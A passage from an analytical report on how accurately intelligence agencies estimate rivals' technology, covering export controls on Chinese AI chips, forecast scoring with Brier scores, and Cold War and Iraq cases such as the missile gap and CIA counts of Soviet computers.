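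The December 2025 act orders yearly surveys, for two years, on whether analysts at five agencies, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, see bias or political pressure in their work. The CIA is not one of the five, but a separate yearly survey covers all the agencies.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, by contrast, had compared American forces with those of rivals and looked for long-term trends since 1973. Its original task, according to the think tank CNAS (2025), was to give the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges", and Hegseth's memo called for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office around his priorities.

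The office had critics long before that. Senator Chuck Grassley called it "wasteful and ineffective", and others said it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to focus on distant threats, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Senator Jack Reed called the closure "shortsighted". The Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget. The episode matters to AI estimates because intelligence agencies mainly study foreign countries, and measuring a lead also requires someone to estimate the American side by the same method.

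Officials can choose a different estimate instead of pressuring analysts. Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat, wrote in the committee's August report that senior officials had apparently discounted American assessments of how a war with Iran would go. Those assessments conflicted with Israeli projections that proved too optimistic. In chip policy, officials can choose among figures from BIS, the intelligence agencies, Nvidia and several think tanks.

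### When controls change what they measure

Export controls change the behaviour that analysts are trying to estimate. Chinese buyers stockpile tools before a ban, so tool imports no longer match capacity. After the ban, they turn to smugglers, rented computing and domestic suppliers, which leave fewer records. A fall in recorded imports may then reflect a real shortage, better concealment, or both.

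Export controls also affect how much evidence exists. When an American company applies for a licence to sell to China, BIS learns what the customer wants and in what quantity. A complete ban removes most of the reason to apply and ends the legal sales that companies report in their accounts. Washington may then know less about China's factories when it most wants to know whether the ban is working.

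A forecast can change policy in a way that stops it from coming true. If officials expect Huawei to make a few million chips and therefore allow Nvidia to sell in China, Chinese companies may buy fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei may make fewer. The low output wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast described what Huawei could do under the old policy. Forecasters should therefore state the policy they assume. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have made without any controls, so nobody can measure the controls' effect directly.

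### Remedies, and the case for secrecy

One remedy is to give the same evidence to rival teams. One team could argue that memory limits Huawei's chip output, and another that wafers do. Each would produce an estimate and name the evidence that would change its mind. This exposes hidden assumptions, but it can't make up for missing evidence. An official can also get the answer he wants by choosing a team's members for their opinions.

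Publishing a range would make it harder for officials to quote only the convenient end. The agencies already publish one for al-Qa'ida's membership, so they have no general rule against it. For Ascend output, they would also need to define what the range counts.

Agencies could also score their forecasts afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, uses the probability that the analyst gave and an outcome of 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't:

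**score = (stated probability − outcome)²**

Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One who gave 95 percent scores 0.0025 if it happens and 0.90 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. A single forecast shows little about an analyst's skill, but of 20 judgements marked "likely", between 11 and 16 should come true.

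Scoring works best with exact percentages, which the Defense Intelligence Agency tried in two of its main product lines in 1976. It also needs outcomes that someone can check. Nobody outside Huawei and perhaps the Chinese government knows how many Ascend chips were made in 2025, so estimates of that number are hard to score. It would be better to ask whether a teardown will find an N+3 die in an AI chip by a certain date, or when a Chinese open-weight model will match GPT-5.5's score on CAISI's tests.

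The US Senate bill S. 4615 would bar intelligence employees from betting on future events in prediction markets when they have secret information about the subject. The ban would last until two years after they left, with an exception for authorised intelligence work. It would keep them from leaking secrets or profiting from them, but it would also make it harder for some of the best-informed people to test their forecasts in public.

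Governments have good reasons to keep their estimates secret. Beijing can find out Huawei's output, so an American estimate would mainly show it how much Washington knows. A narrow, accurate range would suggest a source inside the company, while a very wide one would suggest that China's concealment was working. Even unclassified details can be revealing when combined. In 2026 the Pentagon took 25 years of weapons-test reports off its website, arguing that rivals could use AI to combine them and identify American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*. Critics pointed out that the reports had often embarrassed arms companies and military programmes, and that some direct links still worked.

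Secrecy protects sources, but it also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which is the reason for it. Even so, officials could define the numbers they have already announced without giving much more away. ODNI already has to review finished reports against Directive 203 and prepare its findings for Congress. It could also keep a secret record of which forecasts came true, and publish the scores years later without the forecasts themselves.

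## How past estimates of rivals' technology turned out

The United States has declassified many of its Cold War estimates, and Soviet engineers and historians have since published figures to compare them with. American agencies were wrong by years, or by a factor of ten, on some questions, but did much better on others, including how far the Soviet Union trailed in computing.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

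On 20 September 1949 the CIA wrote in a secret memorandum that the earliest the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already exploded one on 29 August. On 3 September an American weather plane had picked up radioactive dust from the test, but the people who wrote the memorandum evidently didn't know about it.

American analysts' "most probable" date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was almost four years too late. They knew little about Soviet mines and reactors, and judged the programme's pace partly by how much uranium ore they thought it had. The Soviet Union found more ore than they expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had also given Moscow a detailed description of that bomb.

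Air sampling corrected the error within weeks because a nuclear explosion leaves traces that spread across an ocean. A new chip process leaves no comparable traces, and the public had no proof that SMIC could make a 7 nm phone processor until the Mate 60 went on sale.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American agencies tried to forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) it would deploy. Many Americans expected a large Soviet lead, the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

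| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| The 1959 estimate, finished in February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy view | 50 |
| August 1960, CIA view | 150 |
| August 1960, Air Force view | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Number known later | 4, plus a few test pads |

American radars tracked the missile's test flights, so the agencies had good evidence that it worked, but they had almost no evidence of how many Moscow had deployed. They therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want roughly that many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, so Moscow installed only a handful while it waited for a better design.

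Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, corrected the estimate. Corona first returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 it had covered enough of the likely launch areas to show that most of the supposed missiles weren't there. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, also reported that the missile force was small.

The August 1960 forecasts matched the interests of the agencies that made them. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest number, and the agencies competing with it for money gave the lowest. Even the lowest was about ten times too high.

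For much of the 1960s, American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were instead too low, while the Soviet Union built more than 1,000. Analysts could count silos in satellite images once digging had started, but they still had to guess when it would stop.

### Soviet electronics, calculated from official statistics

The closest parallel to today's estimates of Huawei is the CIA's work on Soviet semiconductors and computers. Smith writes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that technical collection was the main tool for studying Soviet nuclear weapons because the country was so closed. It was less useful for studying circuit factories, and electronics analysts relied on Soviet statistics, trade catalogues, emigrants and Western visitors.

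A conference paper by the CIA (1966) warned that the flow of useful figures had "virtually ceased". Moscow had published no output data for semiconductors since 1961. The authors got round this with two equations, whose units are billions of roubles:

**output in 1965 = 5.92 × output in 1956**

**output in 1965 ÷ 61 − output in 1956 ÷ 19.8 = 0.08**

Soviet electronics output is estimated to have grown 5.92-fold from 1956 to 1965. This figure combines official growth figures for 1956 to 1958 with the estimate's one assumption, that output then quadrupled by 1965. A Soviet official remarked that electronics' share of machine-building output had risen by eight percentage points over the period. The output of the whole machine-building industry was worth 19.8 billion roubles in 1956 and 61 billion in 1965. Together, these figures imply that electronics output was worth 1.7 billion roubles in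 1956 and 10.2 billion in 1965.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed growth in output. If output had only tripled after 1958, as the original Soviet plan required, the same equations would give 15.9 billion for 1965. Assuming slower growth gives a larger estimate, because the industry must then have started out bigger for its share to rise by eight points.

The authors then removed parts that the statistics counted twice, which left $10.5 billion. They subtracted $2.7 billion of civilian goods and counted the remaining $7.8 billion as military and space electronics and research. Any error in the total therefore carried over in full to the military figure. If the total had been 20 percent too high, the military figure would have been 29 percent too high.

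### Counting computers

Counts of individual machines are easier to check. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the Soviet Union had made about 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969, compared with 90,000 in the United States. For each model and year, the analysts used either the production suggested by scattered reports or the number of known installations, "whichever was greater". They filled the gaps using plant capacities and the dates when production started and stopped.

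The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) covers the next generation, a family of machines called RYAD or ES that the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360. Przhijalkovskiy, who helped design them, later published production totals for both these and the older machines in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

| Machines | CIA's estimate | Przhijalkovskiy's count |
|---|---|---|
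| Ural-1 | 460 | 183 |
| All Ural models | 1,550 | 699 |
| BESM-3 and BESM-4 | 280 | 441 |
| Minsk-2, Minsk-22 and Minsk-23 | 661 | 1,017 |
| ES-1020, to 1975 | About 825 | 595 |
| ES-1030, to 1975 | About 545 | 310 |

The CIA's figures for the first four rows stop at the end of 1970, while the later counts cover each model's whole production run. Production after 1970 might explain some of the shortfall for the BESM and Minsk machines, but it can't explain why the CIA counted more than twice as many Urals as the factories made. Part of the reason may be that taking the greater of two uncertain numbers tends to push an estimate up.

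The errors partly cancelled out. The CIA estimated 2,491 machines for the three older families together, only 15 percent more than Przhijalkovskiy's figure of 2,157. A fairly accurate total can therefore hide large errors in its parts, which matters to anyone who uses the parts to judge a particular factory.

The CIA estimated that Soviet factories made 1,370 computers of two ES models from 1971 to 1975, about 50% more than the 905 in a later count that also included Bulgarian machines. The CIA had "high confidence" in its figures through 1974, which total 670, and less in its figure of 700 for 1975. If the 670 was right, the factories made at most 235 in 1975, a third of the estimate. If they made more than that in 1975, the high-confidence figures were too high.

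The appendix on method suggests a cause. In 1974 American visitors to the Minsk plant judged that it was producing at a capacity of 400 to 500 computers a year, with two ES-1020s for every older Minsk-32. From this the analysts estimated that it made 300 ES-1020s and 150 Minsk-32s that year. For 1975 they assumed the same capacity and, knowing that production of the Minsk-32 was ending, estimated 400 ES-1020s. In effect, they assumed that the plant would lose no output when it switched models. In the same study, the CIA described such a loss for the next change of models, in 1976. An analyst who multiplies SMIC's wafer capacity by a standard number of chips per wafer risks the same error.

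The counting error did not change the main conclusion. The analysts called the programme "in trouble" because the Soviet bloc had made only 10 to 15 percent of the machines it had planned, and the later count makes the shortfall look larger.

Their forecast was also close, and if anything a little low. They expected that about 5,000 ES computers might be in use in the Soviet Union by 1980. Przhijalkovskiy counts 6,220 Soviet and Bulgarian machines made by then. According to an export table in the same history, the Soviet Union had sold 428 of its own machines to its partners by 1979. Some of the rest stayed in Bulgaria or were waiting to be installed, but East Germany supplied about a hundred more a year. The analysts had seen that a new model, the ES-1022, needed no major change in manufacturing, and the factories made 3,300 of them in five years.

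### Chips that didn't work

The analysts had more trouble with chips. CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) added up estimates for individual plants to put Soviet output in 1972 at 45 million monolithic integrated circuits, the ordinary single-piece kind. It also estimated 40 million hybrids, which combine separate parts on one base. The analysts wrote that information on yield was "practically non-existent", so they could hardly tell how many of the circuits worked.

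The analysts tried to check the estimated total output against demand. Civilian users together needed at most 8 million circuits, and few weapons seemed to use them, so the analysts concluded that usable output was probably only a fraction of the estimate. A report that a factory had to strip parts from three R-20 computers (the ES-1020) on the production line to get another one working supported their conclusion.

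This reasoning was sensible, but military demand was the hardest part to see. Three years later the CIA wrote that the Soviet military had first choice of the better circuits. Civilian computers therefore got what was left, and an analyst who judged Soviet chipmaking by them would underestimate the factories' best work.

Przhijalkovskiy doesn't give a national total for chips, so his history can't be used to check the figure of 45 million. But he confirms that quality was poor. Soviet industry couldn't reliably make the plastic that sealed the circuits, and the circuits often failed.

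Przhijalkovskiy also describes how Polish engineers built their own ES computer in the 1970s, the ES-1032, with chips from the American company Texas Instruments instead of the Soviet copies. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models, but its processor, memory and input channels fitted into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. He concluded that the quality of the components was the only possible reason, which supports the CIA's view that chips held Soviet computers back. But the Polish machine also had a different memory and denser circuit boards, so the chips may not explain the whole difference.

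### Years behind

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the gap by comparing the year the first American customer received a product with the year a Soviet customer received its equivalent. CAISI measures capability lag in much the same way today.

| Technology | Soviet lag by first delivery |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
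| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

The analysts thought accounting for quality and quantity would add about four years to the gap in mainframes and several years to the gap in memory. They suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the rest of the world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983.

The size of the Soviet lag in memory chips depends on how the lag is defined. According to CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR*, an article by a collector, the Soviet plant Angstrem began mass production of a 4-kilobit chip in 1975 and released a 16-kilobit chip in 1978, each a year after Intel's. A source told the CIA that adequate supplies of acceptable 16-kilobit chips existed in mid-1980. The lag for the 16-kilobit chip was therefore one year by release date and about three years by the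 date of adequate supply. Both figures can be accurate, since a plant can make a few good chips long before it can make them reliably.

The CIA also predicted that Soviet factories wouldn't produce 256-kilobit memory until the late 1980s. The prediction was right, and may even have overestimated Soviet progress. According to CPU Shack, the Soviet chipmaker Angstrem made only small experimental batches with very low yields from 1986 to 1988, and the Soviet Union then turned to dies from East Germany. American and Japanese companies were already producing these chips by the time of the CIA's study.

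Judgements about the overall gap were also fairly consistent. A 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, released with CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the Soviet technology available for future weapons about five years behind the West, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The 1985 study predicted that the Soviet Union would fall further behind through the 1980s. Przhijalkovskiy, writing from the Soviet side, agrees that Soviet components fell further and further behind.

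Some insiders are less critical. Malashevich and Malashevich write in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that the first products of the main Soviet chip centre matched the world level and that the lag came later. One of them works for Angstrem, which belonged to the centre. They also write that Soviet agents obtained Western equipment only in tiny quantities, to look at and copy. The CIA, by contrast, described whole production lines, some bought legally and some not.

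*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 CIA report, says the US government had discovered this "massive, well-organized campaign" only in recent years. Much of the new evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave documents to French intelligence in 1981. The discovery barely changed estimates of the Soviet lag, because a finished Soviet computer already included whatever its makers had stolen. It mattered more for forecasts of how the Soviet Union would manage without Western technology. Analysts face the same problem when they estimate how much Chinese models owe to distillation.

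The longest forecast, by contrast, failed because it assumed that the Soviet state would survive, though the experts who made it understood the technology well. In November 1986 a conference of academics, executives and former officials concluded that Soviet information technology was five to ten years or more behind the West and would probably still be five to ten years behind in 1995. CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) records their findings, including the view that the Soviet political system would change little. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. By 1995, according to Przhijalkovskiy, the Moscow plant had stopped making ES computers, and about 1,500 users eventually replaced theirs with second-hand IBM machines.

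### The Soviet economy

Analysts who overestimated the size of the Soviet economy would also overestimate what it could spend on catching up. In the 1950s officials feared that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. By the mid-1980s the CIA put Soviet output at a little over half of American output, while critics, including economists who had left the Soviet Union, thought a third or less was more accurate. Most economists now think the CIA's figure was too high, but they don't agree on the true one because Soviet prices didn't reflect what goods were worth to buyers.

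Soviet statistics caused much of the error. American analysts tried to correct them, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the figures were too inflated for the corrections to work. In one case, factories sent finished ball bearings back to the steel mills, which melted them down and counted the metal again.

The CIA was better at judging the direction of the Soviet economy. It correctly warned in 1977 that growth was slowing for lasting reasons. In 1988 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were failing and in many cases may have damaged production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reports Soviet Decline in Economy*. But the CIA was too pessimistic about oil. In 1977 it predicted that Soviet output would fall to between 8 and 10 million barrels a day by 1985. Actual output that year was nearly 12 million.

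In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. Its count of tanks and missiles had not changed, but new information showed that they cost the Soviet Union far more to make than analysts had thought. Low staffing may have contributed to such errors. A later CIA review found that eight or nine analysts followed the Soviet bloc's chemical industries in the 1950s and only two in the 1980s.

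### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged, mostly with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, American inspectors searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

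In 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the agencies had thought. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, so they took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. Their judgements about biological weapons also relied heavily on one source, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not questioned themselves.

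Some of the dissenters on Iraq's nuclear programme were right. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted the programme. The classified estimate, which Congress could read, included both objections, but the shorter public version left out much of the doubt.

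### Studies that score many forecasts

Famous cases are a poor sample because people remember surprises and forget forecasts that came true. A few studies have instead scored large numbers of forecasts.

The best-known study of government forecasts is *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence manager Alan Barnes. They compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts did very well, usually giving high probabilities to events that occurred and low ones to events that didn't, and seldom giving odds near 50 percent. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and forecasts were more accurate on easier questions than on harder ones. The most common fault was too little confidence, so events the analysts rated as likely happened more often than they had estimated.

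Barnes had managed the analysts he studied, and they were used to writing exact percentages, which many agencies avoid. They mostly covered politics and security in the Middle East and Africa. The result is good evidence that intelligence analysts can forecast well, but it doesn't measure how well they estimate factory output.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported less favorable results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He later helped run a team in a forecasting contest held by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers answered about 500 questions, and the best 2 percent in one year stayed well ahead in the next, so skill explained more of their success than luck did.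 Most of the questions closed within a year and had a clear answer.

These results may not carry over to rare technical surprises. Suppose a rival makes an unexpected breakthrough in one year out of twenty, and an analyst gives it a 5 percent chance every year. Her Brier score is 0.0025 in each of the 19 years without a breakthrough and 0.9025 in the year with one. Her average is 0.0475, far better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50 percent. Her probabilities are also perfectly calibrated, but because they were the same every year, they gave no warning of the breakthrough.

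Trends are easier to estimate than secrets. The 1985 forecast of Soviet memory chips worked because the lag had causes that changed slowly, such as poor materials and low yields. Only a few people knew about Fuchs's help to the Soviet bomb programme, and no trend in ore or reactors would have revealed it. Estimating SMIC's capacity two years from now is more like forecasting Soviet memory chips, while guessing when a Chinese EUV machine will make working chips is closer to detecting Fuchs's help.

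Technical estimates, such as those of Ascend output, are also harder to score, because a rival's production records may stay secret for decades. Fifty forecasts about Chinese chips might all depend on the same assumption about yield and be wrong together, so they are a much weaker test of an analyst's skill than fifty forecasts about fifty countries. Studies of this kind also score only the forecasts that somebody made, so an event that nobody thought to forecast doesn't lower anyone's average.
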